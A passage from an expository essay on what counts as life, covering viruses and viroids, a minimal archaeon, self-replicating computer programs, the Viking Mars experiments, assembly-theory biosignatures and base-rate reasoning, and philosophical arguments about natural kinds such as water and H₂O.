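The mule counts as alive because of its ancestors, and the artificial bacterium because of its possible descendants. The flame qualifies on neither ground. But suppose the laboratory builds an exact copy of a mule. The copy eats, breathes and kicks, but the definition excludes it because it has no ancestors and can't have descendants. Few people would say that the original mule was alive and the copy wasn't. The population reply is a reasonable account of what evolves, but whether a particular animal is alive seems to depend mostly on how it maintains itself.

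### Viruses, viroids and prions

A virus particle is genetic material in a protein coat. Inside a cell, its genes direct the production of new coats and often of enzymes that copy the genome. The cell supplies energy, raw materials and ribosomes, which build proteins. Viruses are chemical systems, and they evolve, as new strains of influenza show every year. "Self-sustaining" is therefore the only part of the definition that could exclude them. It excludes them if it requires a system to have its own machinery, but not if it only means that nobody has to tend the system.

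According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some people hold that virus particles are alive, some that they are not, and some that a virus is alive only in an infected cell and is otherwise like a seed. The biologist Patrick Forterre argues, in Koh and Ling's summary, that a virus is an assembly of organs that converts the cell it infects into a viral organism. This fits viruses that take over a cell completely, but it fits less well when a virus such as HIV inserts its genes into a cell's DNA and stays inactive, because the cell then functions much as before. The comparison with a seed is also inexact, because a seed has its own ribosomes and needs little more than water, air and warmth to start using them.

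Viroids are simpler than any virus. A viroid is a loop of RNA, typically 250 to 400 nucleotides long, that infects plants. It has no coat and no genes for proteins, so it depends on the plant even for the enzyme that copies it. The copying introduces errors, and some copies spread better than others, so viroids evolve. Whether they count as alive depends, as it does for viruses, on what "self-sustaining" means. Anyone who counts viruses as alive because they evolve in nature without anyone maintaining them should count viroids as well.

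A prion copies only its shape, by forcing a protein that the host has made from its own gene to misfold. The same protein can misfold in more than one way, so there are different strains of prion. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that their copying allows cumulative evolution. It adds that people rarely classify prions as life because they are inactive in most settings and rather simple. But the Darwinian definition has no condition about activity or complexity. Its defenders must either rely again on the strict reading of "self-sustaining" or admit that the definition wrongly includes prions.

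They could also strengthen the evolutionary condition. Koh and Ling mention a definition by Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues that requires "open-ended evolutionary capacities". This would probably exclude prions, because a single protein has only so many stable shapes and would eventually run out of new variants. It wouldn't clearly exclude viroids. Each unit of RNA can be one of four kinds, so a viroid with 300 units has 4³⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible sequences, although most of them presumably wouldn't produce a working viroid.

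### A cell with almost no metabolism

Viruses have no ribosomes, and most cells have both ribosomes and a metabolism of their own. In *A cellular entity retaining only its replicative core* (May 2025), Harada, Nishimura and colleagues described a cell that seems to have ribosomes but hardly any metabolism. They named it *Candidatus* Sukunaarchaeum mirabile.

The discovery was an accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025). The team was studying a single-celled marine alga that houses bacteria in an external pouch. When they isolated one alga and sequenced all the DNA that came with it, they found a loop of 238,000 base pairs (the units of DNA) belonging to an archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles a bacterium but has a separate ancestry. The smallest archaeal genome on record had 490,000. They suspected that the loop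 was only a fragment of a genome and that a software error had made it look complete, so they repeated the sequencing with other technologies, assembled the results with several programs, and got the same loop every time.

ZME Science's *The Strangest Microbe Ever Found Straddles The Line Between Life and Non-Life* reports that Sukunaarchaeum has 189 genes for proteins, and that more than half of them help copy and read its DNA. It has almost no recognisable genes for extracting energy from food or for making amino acids and vitamins. Presumably it takes what it needs from a host.

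The bacterium *Carsonella ruddii*, which lives inside sap-feeding insects, has an even smaller genome of about 159,000 base pairs. Unlike Sukunaarchaeum, it still has genes for making nutrients, which it supplies to its host, but it has lost much of its ability to reproduce on its own. It therefore comes closer than Sukunaarchaeum to meeting a metabolic definition of life, but falls further short of one that requires independent reproduction. A definition that required both abilities in full might exclude both microbes.

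Sukunaarchaeum fits the Darwinian definition about as well as a virus does. It is chemical and presumably evolves, but whether it is self-sustaining depends on how that term is interpreted. Takuro Nakayama, who led the team, told Quanta Magazine that a fundamental gap still separates it from viruses because it has its own ribosomes.

We could build this into the definition by requiring a living system to make its own proteins. Genome size would then be irrelevant, which is an advantage because some giant viruses have far more DNA than Sukunaarchaeum. Some of them also have genes for part of the protein-making process, according to a Nautilus article quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, but no known virus has its own ribosomes. The condition separates cells from viruses very well, but it would also exclude the naked RNA organisms that Cleland and Chyba discuss, in which RNA would have performed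 the functions of both genes and proteins. It is therefore more useful for classifying modern organisms than for defining life.

All of these conclusions are based on a genome. Nobody has seen the organism or identified its host, and many of its genes match nothing in the databases. The team thinks these genes make large proteins in the cell membrane that help the organism interact with its host. The microbiologist Puri López-García, who was not involved, sees a slim possibility that some of them are metabolic genes that have changed too much to be recognized. *Current Biology* published the study in October 2026. Playtech's *Microbul care împinge viața la limită revine cu o confirmare importantă*, a Romanian news report, describes this version as more cautious than the preprint about the organism's status.

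### Evolution without chemistry

Deleting the word "chemical" from the Darwinian definition makes it purely functional. Life is then any self-sustaining system capable of Darwinian evolution, which might include a computer program.

If reproduction were enough to count as alive, programs would qualify too easily. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation by Walter Fontana in which mathematical functions act on one another at random and produce new functions. The identity function, which returns its input, often took over. It reproduces because it returns another copy of itself when it acts on a copy of itself, but the copies are all the same, so selection cannot favor one over another.

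Programs do evolve in Thomas Ray's Tierra, which he described in 1991. Ray wrote a self-copying program, the "ancestor", for a simulated computer, and let its descendants compete for memory and processor time while mutations altered them. Parasites soon evolved that reproduced by using other programs' copying instructions, much as a virus uses a cell's ribosomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia says nobody had expected them. The other programs then evolved defences against the parasites, and an arms race followed. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) also mentions symbiosis among the programs.

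Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wanted to know whether replicators could arise without a handwritten ancestor. They filled a "soup" with 2¹⁷ = 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. In their language, BFF, only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program of 128 bytes, and separated the halves again. Some instructions copy a byte from one place to another, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. The team set no goal and gave no rewards. But if a self-replicator S meets another program F, it can turn F into a copy of itself:

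S + F → 2S.

The team detected replicators by their effect on the whole soup. The team computed a score by taking the variety of the soup's bytes and subtracting the soup's compressed size, both in bits per byte. Random bytes have a variety of 8 and don't compress, so they score 8 − 8 = 0. If the soup consists of copies of one program whose 64 bytes are all different, the variety is log₂ 64 = 6, but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the score is nearly 6. A sudden rise in the score therefore indicates that a replicator has taken over.

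A self-replicating program took over within about 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. In runs of 128 epochs, this happened 3 times in 1,000, so the random starting programs rarely included a successful replicator. When the team planted a handwritten replicator, it took over within 128 epochs 22% of the time. With no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, about half of the long runs still produced a takeover. The team concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

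A later paper by some of the same researchers casts doubt on part of this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test for individual programs in *BFF*. It runs a program next to random bytes, then runs the resulting copy next to fresh random bytes, continuing for five generations in several parallel trials. The program counts as a replicator if the copies reliably preserve at least 48 of its 64 bytes. The team then compared the soup with the much simpler method of generating random programs and testing each one.

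| Method | Average number of programs tested before finding a replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in a soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The last method needs about 53 times fewer programs than the soup. (The paper gives 25, apparently because it counts interactions in the soup, each of which yields two programs.) Interaction is evidently not a particularly good way to find replicators. But Knierim and colleagues agree that replicators can't spread without interaction, and they can't evolve without spreading.

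The results also depend on the language. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared in billions of executions, although handwritten ones often took over once the team planted them. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the team could write was 60 bytes long. Experiments with a simulated Z80, a real processor, gave the best evidence of selection. Early replicators copied themselves by a roundabout method, and later ones that used the processor's memory-copying instructions usually replaced them.

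### The dispute over strong artificial life

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues treat a takeover by self-replicators as the transition from "pre-life" to life. Supporters of strong artificial life hold that a program with the right organisation would literally be alive, while those of weak artificial life regard such programs only as useful models.

Critics of the strong view argue that a representation isn't the thing it represents. A simulated storm, for example, doesn't make anyone wet. But this objection is much less convincing for copying. When a program in Tierra copies itself, there really are two strings of instructions in memory where there was one before, and strings that spread faster really do become more common. So if evolution by natural selection were enough for life, it would be hard to deny that these programs were alive.

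Koh and Ling argue that we can count any organism, biological or digital, as alive if it can be described as a computer that runs self-modifying code and reproduces. They support the comparison with an experiment in which biologists put the genome of one species of bacterium into a cell of another species and "booted up" the cell with it. The experiment suggests that a genome is something like a program. But it required a complete cell, with membranes and working ribosomes, so it gives little support to the idea that a program could be alive without a cell.

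A better argument against digital life is that the programs don't maintain themselves. An ordinary memory chip loses its contents in a fraction of a second unless its circuits keep rewriting them, and the circuits do this whether the contents are replicators or random bytes. People also have to build the computer and supply it with electricity. On Benner's account of "self-sustaining", the programs may fail the definition even without the word "chemical", because they depend on people to keep them running. A solar-powered computer could perhaps run unattended for years, but the programs still wouldn't repair it.

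According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, objections that life requires chemical embodiment rule out strong artificial life by fiat. That criticism is fair when someone insists on chemistry without giving a reason. The argument about maintenance does give a reason, and it also applies to some chemical replicators. A viroid does no more to maintain its host plant's enzymes than a program in Tierra does to maintain the processor, so anyone who uses this argument against Tierra should probably say that viroids aren't alive either.

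"Open-ended" evolution might exclude Tierra as well, since Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe its dynamics as interesting but limited. But that would be a defect of one system, and someone might write a better one. It is unsettled whether Tierra's parasites are alive, so they don't refute a functional definition that includes them or a chemical definition that excludes them. They do weaken Benner's defense of the word "chemical". He believes that anything with the attributes of life would be chemical, but the ability to evolve by natural selection evidently doesn't require chemistry.

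## Using a definition to detect life

Evolution is usually too slow for a lander to observe, so searches for life on other planets have to rely on quicker signs, such as metabolism or an unusually complicated molecule. Engineers can hardly alter a lander's instruments after launch, and they have to use them on soil whose chemistry isn't fully known. Partly for this reason, NASA's two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, gave conflicting results.

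### What Viking found

Each Viking lander could carry only 32 kilograms of scientific instruments, according to Drew Ex Machina's *NASA's Viking Mission* (2022). The planners therefore chose a few of the many experiments researchers had proposed, relying partly on what biologists thought Martian life would be like.

The Labeled Release experiment tested for metabolism. The instrument moistened a small sample of soil with a weak solution of nutrients, such as formate and glycine, labeled with radioactive carbon. Any microbes that fed on the nutrients would give off radioactive gas, which a detector would register. As a control, the instrument heated another portion of soil to 160 °C for three hours, which should have killed any microbes, and then gave it the same nutrients.

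At both landing sites, the fresh soil soon gave off radioactive gas and the heated soil gave off almost none. This met the criteria for life that the experimenters had set before the mission. Cleland and Chyba quote Harold Klein, the head of the Viking biology team, who wrote in 1978 that scientists would almost certainly have taken these data as presumptive evidence of biology if there had been no results from the other experiments.

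But when the instrument added a second dose of nutrients, the amount of gas fell, whereas living microbes should have released more. Many scientists suspected that the soil contained an oxidizing chemical, such as hydrogen peroxide, that broke down the nutrients. Heating could have destroyed this chemical as well as killing microbes, so the control couldn't rule it out. If these scientists were right, the soil passed the test for much the same reason that a flame meets a metabolic definition of life.

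The result that persuaded most scientists came from another instrument, the gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer (GCMS). It heated soil to as much as 500 °C, separated the vapours that came off, and identified them by the masses of their molecules and fragments. It found no organic molecules from Mars, with a detection limit of a few parts per billion. The GCMS wasn't designed to detect life, but Cleland and Chyba say that it became a life-detection experiment based on a biochemical definition. In effect, scientists treated organic molecules as necessary for life and concluded that Mars, or at least the soil they had sampled, lacked them.

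If the GCMS had found organic molecules, that wouldn't have shown that Mars had life, because meteorites also contain them, as DavidDarling.info's *Viking gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer* points out. Their absence would have been much more informative, but the GCMS could only show that they were below its detection limit. Cleland and Chyba cite a 2001 estimate that the instrument would have missed as many as a million bacterial cells per gram of soil.

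The GCMS could miss this many cells despite its sensitivity. The National Academies' *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) equates 10 nanograms of carbon with about 3 million bacteria of the smallest possible size. A million such bacteria in a gram of soil would contain about 3.3 nanograms of carbon, or roughly three parts per billion. Larger bacteria contain much more carbon, but heating breaks them down into many different substances, each of which may be too scarce to detect. The report says that a test perfectly suited to the organisms might detect life from only a few live cells. The GCMS result was therefore good evidence against abundant microbes in the soil but very weak evidence against sparse ones.

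Later discoveries weakened it further. In 2008 the Phoenix lander found perchlorate in Martian soil, a salt that destroys organic molecules when heated with them. Rafael Navarro-González, who reinterpreted the Viking data, told Chromatography Online that the soil contained organic molecules at parts per million, about a thousand times more than the Viking team had concluded (*GCMS results Mars reevaluated 35 years later*). Klaus Biemann, who had led that team, disputed this. But the chemical explanation of the Labeled Release result doesn't depend on the GCMS, and most scientists still prefer it.

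### Counting the steps in a molecule

The chemist Leroy Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and their colleagues developed assembly theory, which offers a test for life that doesn't look for any particular substance. According to the theory, only living things or their technology make large numbers of identical complex molecules. Its measure of complexity is the assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts if anything already built can be reused.

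*Understanding Assembly Indices*, a guide by members of Cronin's group, explains the assembly index with the word ABRACADABRA. Building ABRACAD from single letters takes six steps. We made ABRA along the way, so we can add it in one more step, and the index is 7.

For molecules, the basic parts are bonds, not atoms, and the count leaves out hydrogen. Two pieces join by sharing one or more atoms. Cyclopentane is a ring of five carbon atoms held together by five identical bonds, and we can make it in three steps:

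1. Join two bonds to make a chain of two.
2. Join two of these chains to make a chain of four.
3. Add a fifth bond that closes the ring.

Its index is therefore 3. In general, for a molecule with N bonds,

index = (N − 1) − Σ(k − 1),

where the sum covers the pieces we reuse, k is the number of bonds in each, and we choose the pieces that save the most steps. Cyclopentane has five bonds and reuses one piece with two bonds, so its index is 4 − 1 = 3.

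Repetition keeps a molecule's assembly index low, so a long but repetitive molecule doesn't count as complicated. Vimal, Parzych and colleagues (2025), in *Open, Reproducible Calculation of Assembly Indices*, give an index of 6 for anthracene, which has three fused rings and 16 bonds. A chain of 1,024 identical bonds would have an index of only 10, because each step can double its length. The steps needn't be reactions a chemist could carry out.

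A high index is supposed to indicate life because the number of possible products grows at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has 34 equally likely outcomes and only one leads to the right molecule. The chance of getting 15 steps right is then

(1/34)¹⁵ ≈ 10⁻²³,

which is about one molecule in a mole, far too few to detect. Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, simulated three million branching sets of possible steps, with very unequal probabilities, and found that the chance fell to about this level for indices between 15 and 20. A cell can make such a molecule repeatedly because its enzymes favour the right outcome at each step. But the calculation assumes that lifeless chemistry is undirected, and some lifeless processes strongly favour particular structures.

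### The threshold of 15

To measure the index without knowing a molecule's structure, Marshall and colleagues broke molecules apart in a mass spectrometer and counted the peaks the fragments produced. Complicated molecules tend to break into more kinds of fragment. In a test on more than a hundred known molecules, the correlation between the number of peaks and the calculated index was 0.89, which leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained (1 − 0.89² ≈ 0.21).

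The team then tested mixtures. They fragmented up to 15 of the most abundant ions in each and took the highest estimated index. The biological samples included bacteria, yeast, seawater, beer and whisky. The non-biological ones included several minerals and the products of a Miller–Urey experiment, in which electric sparks pass through a mixture of simple gases. The team analysed some samples without knowing what they were, including a piece of the Murchison meteorite and biological material about 14 million years old. Only samples produced by living things gave values above about 15.

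Some samples that living things had made or altered, including bay sediment and some of the whisky, scored below 15. Marshall and colleagues accept these as false negatives, because they claim only that a high index in an abundant molecule is a sufficient condition for life or technology, not a necessary one. They also write in their discussion that the method avoids false negatives, presumably a slip for false positives. The whisky therefore doesn't count against their claim, but an abundant molecule with a high index that neither life nor technology had produced would refute it.

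Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, looked for such a molecule among minerals. Heteropolyanions are charged clusters in which oxygen binds several other elements. They can assemble by themselves in water and later become part of a crystal. The team calculated their assembly indices both exactly and by the method Marshall and colleagues used, which counts the first bond as a step and doesn't always find the shortest route.

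| Molecule or cluster | Index by the 2021 method | Exact index |
|---|---|---|
| Asparagine (an amino acid) | 7 | 6 |
| Tryptophan (an amino acid) | 12 | 11 |
| Cluster in fluor-uvite, a tourmaline | 14 | 11 |
| Cluster in vanarsite | 16 | 11 |
| Cluster in paddlewheelite | 17 | 13 |
| Cluster in ewingite | 20 | 18 |
| Cluster in ilmajokite | 21 | 18 |

The clusters in ewingite and ilmajokite have indices above 15 by either method. Ewingite's cluster contains 24 uranium atoms and 30 carbonate groups, but its index is only 18 because many of its parts repeat. No organism assembles these clusters, though life may have contributed indirectly to ewingite by putting oxygen into the air. Hazen and colleagues note that sunlight and the loss of hydrogen to space could also oxidize a lifeless planet.

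### Do the minerals refute the test?

Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life*, replied that the threshold of 15 applies only to organic molecules with covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. They expect other kinds of object to have different thresholds, because the number of steps depends on the building blocks. They also objected that Hazen's team had calculated the indices and not measured them. The theory needs an abundance as well as an index. Its measure of the total assembly in a sample is

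A = Σ e^(aᵢ) (nᵢ − 1)/N,

where aᵢ is the index of the i-th kind of object, nᵢ is the number of copies, and N is the total number of objects. A single copy adds nothing, however complicated it is. Walker and colleagues argue that heteropolyanions in solution keep combining with other ions in many different ways, so it is probably impossible to count identical copies.

In *Reply to ‘Experimental measurement of assembly indices are required’*, Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024) answer that the bonds in their clusters are largely covalent and that they used bonds as building blocks, as the theory's developers do. They add that these minerals form crystals up to a millimetre across, which suggests that the original solution held at least a billion copies of each cluster. They accept that minerals might need a higher threshold, perhaps just under 25. But they argue that if the theory applies only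 to organic molecules, it can't be the sole basis of a test that makes no assumptions about alien chemistry.

Walker and colleagues are narrowing the original claim. The 2021 paper called abundant complex molecules "universal biosignatures" and said the test should work for any organism made of molecules, whatever elements they contained. The narrower claim has some independent support, since it is reasonable to expect the threshold to depend on the building blocks. The minerals don't refute it either, because an instrument that examines only organic molecules wouldn't mistake ewingite for life. But this makes the test much less general than the 2021 paper suggested.

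Even for organic molecules, the threshold may vary. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) describes it as an empirical value for the water-based organic chemistry that researchers have studied. *The Physics of Causation* (2026) argues that it depends on sample size, because a larger sample is more likely to contain detectable numbers of rare products. Its simple model puts the threshold at about 13 for small laboratory samples and about 16 for a lifeless system containing 1,000 moles of material. Cronin says in Scientific American that the threshold could also differ on planets very unlike Earth. To find the value for such a planet by experiment, researchers would need samples from similar chemistry that they already knew to be lifeless.

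*Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025) proposes searching for counterexamples by rewarding chemists who produce detectable amounts of high-index molecules in a single vessel, starting from one-carbon molecules. Tryptophan, with an index of 14, is among the most complicated molecules it lists as having formed without life. But *Metrology of Complexity* gives tryptophan an index of 12, and the exact count is 11. Such differences could decide whether a molecule falls above or below a threshold of 15, so a competition would first have to specify the counting method.

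*Elemental Stoichiometry as an Ecological Biosignature with Applications to Life Detection* (2026) notes that current space missions could easily miss life because nearly all the molecules they could detect fall below the threshold. *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry* (2026) reports some progress with simpler measurements. A machine-learning model predicted indices from spectra of unfragmented molecules with a third of the error of baseline methods. But in simulated data from repeated fragmentation, small differences between instruments could double the error. An error of a few steps matters little for a molecule with an index of 30, but it could make a lifeless sample with an index of 13 appear to contain life.

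### How often a positive result is right

Even an accurate test will usually be wrong when it indicates life, if life is rare enough. Suppose a test detects life at 95% of inhabited sites and gives a false alarm at 1% of lifeless ones, and that one site in a thousand is inhabited. Among 100,000 sites, 100 are inhabited, and the test detects 95 of them. It also gives false alarms at 999 of the 99,900 lifeless sites. The proportion of positive results that are correct is therefore

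95/(95 + 999) ≈ 0.087,

or about 9%. A negative result is much more reliable, since only 5 of the 98,906 sites that test negative are inhabited.

The result depends heavily on how common life is. If half of all sites were inhabited, about 99% of the same test's positive results would be correct. Nobody knows the proportion, so two scientists can agree completely about how an instrument works and still reasonably disagree about whether it has found life.

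A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. If we retest the 1,094 positive sites with equal accuracy, about 90 inhabited sites and 10 lifeless ones will pass again, so 90% of the remaining positives will be correct. But repeating the Labeled Release experiment on the same soil wouldn't help in this way, because an oxidant that caused one false alarm would cause another. The Viking scientists had good reason to compare its result with that of the GCMS, which worked on a different principle. However, the GCMS was much less sensitive to small numbers of cells, so its negative result couldn't show that the Labeled Release result was a false alarm.

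When life is rare, a test that misses most of it can be worth using if it gives far fewer false alarms. A test that detected only 10% of inhabited sites but gave false alarms at just 0.01% of lifeless ones would find 10 of the 100 inhabited sites and give about 10 false alarms. About half of its positive results would be correct, compared with 9% for the more sensitive test. This is the best argument for assembly theory's high threshold.

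Showing that the false-alarm rate is so low is difficult. A test with a 1% rate has about a 5% chance of giving no false alarms in 300 independent lifeless samples (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so we would need about 300 clean results to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%. For 0.01%, we would need about 30,000. Marshall and colleagues describe only about ten kinds of nonliving material, so their clean record is encouraging but can't establish a very low rate. The samples must also resemble the place where the test will be used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that claiming to have found a sign of life requires ruling out every lifeless explanation, and there may always be some nobody has considered.

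### Grading evidence and flagging anomalies

One way to proceed without a settled definition is to report how far the evidence has got. In 2021 James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and several colleagues proposed a scale called Confidence of Life Detection, which has seven levels:

1. Researchers detect a signal that life might have produced.
2. They rule out contamination.
3. They show that life could produce the signal in that environment.
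4. They rule out all known nonbiological sources there.
5. They find a second, independent sign of life.
6. Further observations rule out alternative explanations that others have proposed since the announcement.
7. Independent follow-up observations confirm behaviour that the biological explanation predicts.

The Labeled Release result arguably reached level 3, since microbes on Earth had produced similar responses, but not level 4, because nobody could rule out an oxidant. Reporting it this way would have told people more than either "life" or "no life". Level 6 comes after level 4 because researchers may think of new explanations later. Levels aren't probabilities, so two claims at level 4 can deserve different degrees of confidence if life is much more likely on one planet than on the other.

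The scale is also of limited use for choosing what to look for, because it applies only after someone has noticed a signal and thought that life might explain it. Carol Cleland is mainly concerned with the stage before that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she fears that definitions will make us overlook unfamiliar forms of life, and that even operational definitions contain some hidden dogma. She would replace them with tentative criteria, which are features that researchers use to pick out anomalies worth investigating and can revise as they learn more. Whether something meets the criteria doesn't determine whether it is alive.

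An assembly index of 15 could be used as part of an operational definition of life or as a tentative criterion. If it is part of a definition, ewingite is a false inclusion and the definition has to change. If it is a tentative criterion, ewingite is an anomaly that turned out to have a chemical explanation, and the criterion worked as intended. The test in the base-rate example is likewise a poor way to decide whether a site is inhabited, because only 9% of its positive results are correct. It is still useful as a tentative criterion, because it narrows 100,000 sites to 1,094 and keeps 95 of the 100 inhabited ones.

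Tentative criteria are most useful when anomalies are easy to follow up. A biologist who sees something odd in a pond can take another sample the same afternoon, but a planetary scientist may need a new spacecraft. When Cleland and Chyba wrote in 2002, no mission since Viking had carried experiments dedicated to finding life on another world. Even with tentative criteria, the limit on weight forces designers to choose some features and leave out others. Calling the choice tentative doesn't make the instrument more flexible, but it should affect how scientists interpret a negative result.

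Flagging anomalies also requires knowing what is normal. The Viking biologists knew reasonably well how microbes would respond to the nutrients they supplied, but much less about how lifeless Martian soil would respond. They didn't know that the soil contained perchlorate, which the Phoenix lander detected 32 years later.

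## Asking whether a theory could replace the definition: water, jade, species and planets

Cleland and Chyba argue that definitions of life keep failing because biologists are trying to define life too early. They compare biologists to someone trying to define water before anyone knew about molecules.

### The argument from water

The argument that Cleland and Chyba gave in 2002 runs roughly as follows:

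1. A definition states the meaning of a word by analysing a concept we already have.
2. This works for categories such as "bachelor".
3. But a natural kind has a nature apart from the features by which we recognise it, and our concept may not include that nature.
4. So if life is a natural kind, we can't find out what it is by analysing our concept of it.
5. People found out what water is by developing a theory of molecules. Until then, they could only argue about which of its familiar properties mattered.
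6. We have no comparable theory of living things, so arguments about the definition of life will continue until we do.

In 2002 they hoped that a theory might eventually yield a theoretical identity for life, a statement as precise as "water is H₂O". They went further in a later book chapter, quoted in an article from the University of Colorado Boulder, calling the project of defining life fundamentally mistaken and saying that we need "not a definition but a general theory of the nature of living systems".

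Chemists needed theory as well as measurements to establish that water is H₂O. Antoine Lavoisier discovered in 1783 that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. One gram of hydrogen combines with about eight grams of oxygen, but we can't work out from this alone how many atoms of each are in a molecule. If the molecule is HO, as John Dalton supposed, an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it is H₂O, an oxygen atom weighs sixteen times as much. Weighing can't decide between these formulas because both fit the result. It helps to know that two litres of hydrogen combine with one litre of oxygen, but only if we assume, as Amedeo Avogadro did, that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules. Jöns Jacob Berzelius established the formula about forty years after Lavoisier's discovery, according to Cleland (2022), in *Thoughts on Benner’s “Life, the Universe,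 and the Scientific Method”*.

### Kripke, Putnam and Twin Earth

Step 3 relies on work from the 1970s by the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. They argued against the view that a word like "water" refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. If that view were right, we could learn what water is by analysing the description.

Putnam asks us to imagine Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical structure, which he abbreviates as XYZ. In 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the relevant chemistry, an Earthling and his twin would have described their liquids in exactly the same way. Putnam held that they were nevertheless talking about different things, because the Earthling used "water" for whatever had the same nature as the liquid around him. On this view,

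x is water if and only if x is the same kind of stuff as our samples of water,

and scientists have to find out what makes something the same kind of stuff.

Kripke argued similarly about gold. If we discovered that an optical illusion had made gold look yellow when it was really blue, we would conclude that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Iron pyrites looks like gold but isn't gold. If gold is the element with 79 protons, nothing with a different number of protons could have been gold, whatever it looked like. So a statement can be true in every possible case, as a theoretical definition has to be, even if people needed laboratories to discover it.

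Applied to life, this approach could count something as alive if it is the same kind of thing as oaks, rabbits and bacteria. But these organisms share several important features. They are made mostly of carbon compounds and water, they maintain themselves, and they descend from a common ancestor. Organisms that arose independently on Mars would not be alive if common descent is what makes something the same kind, but they might be if self-maintenance is. Our samples of water also share several features, such as containing oxygen, but chemists had a good reason to focus on the whole molecule, because it explains so much of how water behaves. A theory of life would need to give us a similar reason to choose one shared feature over the others.

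### What people call water

If people call a liquid water because they think it is H₂O, they should think that liquids they call water contain more H₂O than liquids they don't. Malt (1994) tested this in *Water Is Not H2O*, which reports four experiments with 159 undergraduates. The students estimated that tea is 91% H₂O and salt water only 83%, although people call salt water "water" and don't normally call tea that. Neither the presence of H₂O nor its proportion explained well which liquids people call water. Malt suggests that a liquid's use, location and source may matter too. Several researchers have since argued that hidden structure is important despite these results.

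Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, asked ordinary people about Twin Earth. Each of the 600 online participants read one story about water, gold or tigers. In some stories, something on Twin Earth looked just like the familiar kind but had a different inner structure, and in others it also looked different. Participants could say that it belonged to the kind, that it didn't belong, or that it belonged in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, didn't. The table covers the 391 people who answered both comprehension questions correctly.

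| Story | In one sense yes, in another no | Belongs | Doesn't belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, same appearance | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold, same appearance | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tigers, same appearance | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water, different appearance | 15% | 4% | 81% |
| Gold, different appearance | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Tigers, different appearance | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Only a quarter gave Putnam's answer about the liquid that looked like water. In a second experiment, 182 people rated their agreement with each half of the mixed answer from 1 to 7. When the appearance was the same, average agreement was 4.73 that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind and 4.39 that there is a sense in which it doesn't.

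The setting also affected people's answers. Participants were more willing to count the Twin Earth liquid as water when a town had banned unapproved pools of water than when a university department had to supply water for a science test. The team found the same pattern when it asked 193 graduate students, mostly at elite universities, whether genetically altered fish were salmon. These effects were fairly small, accounting for about 4% to 7% of the variation in the answers.

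Tobia and colleagues think the best explanation is that words like "water" have two senses, one based on appearance and use and the other on underlying structure. But they accept that people might have given the mixed answer to mean "sort of". Someone might say that a man who is 5 feet 11 inches is tall in one sense and not in another, although "tall" has only one relevant sense. The researchers suggest testing people on a case like this to help decide between the two explanations.

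Cleland and Chyba can accept these findings, because they already concede that "H₂O" doesn't capture the everyday meaning of "water". They think "water is H₂O" summarises a discovery about water rather than defining an English word. But the findings cast doubt on Putnam's claim that the ordinary word refers only to things with the right structure. If "life" has two senses in the same way, a theory of life would explain one of them, and people who used the word in the other sense wouldn't be wrong.

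### Is water really H₂O?

Cleland now doubts that "water is H₂O" is a theoretical identity at all. She points out that a single molecule of H₂O doesn't expand when it freezes and has no triple point (the temperature and pressure at which ice, liquid and vapour can coexist). Also, even the purest water contains more than H₂O molecules, because some of them react to form ions:

2H₂O ⇌ H₃O⁺ + OH⁻.

At 25 °C, a litre of pure water contains about 55.5 moles of H₂O and 10⁻⁷ moles of OH⁻. There is therefore one OH⁻ ion for every

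55.5/10⁻⁷ ≈ 560 million

molecules of H₂O. The molecules also form weak bonds with one another, and these bonds explain why ice takes up more room than liquid water.

One could reply that water is whatever forms when many H₂O molecules come together. This covers the ions and the weak bonds, so it seems to be a necessary and sufficient condition for pure water. But the definition is much less informative than chemical theory, because we can learn what forms only from the theory. It also doesn't specify how much salt or tea we can add before the liquid stops being water.

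Even with a theory, we may still have to choose what to count as water. Heavy water contains a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. It freezes at 3.8 °C and eventually poisons animals that drink nothing else. Chemists count it as water because they classify elements by their number of protons. But the theory also covers neutrons, so someone could give heavy water a separate name without making a chemical error.

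Cleland concludes that scientific theories don't supply necessary and sufficient conditions for natural kinds. This goes further than the 2002 paper, which used "water is H₂O" as an example of the kind of statement biologists might one day make about life. If she is right, even a successful theory of life might not define it, although the theory could explain why viruses reproduce only in cells and why mules can live without reproducing.

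### Jade, species and planets

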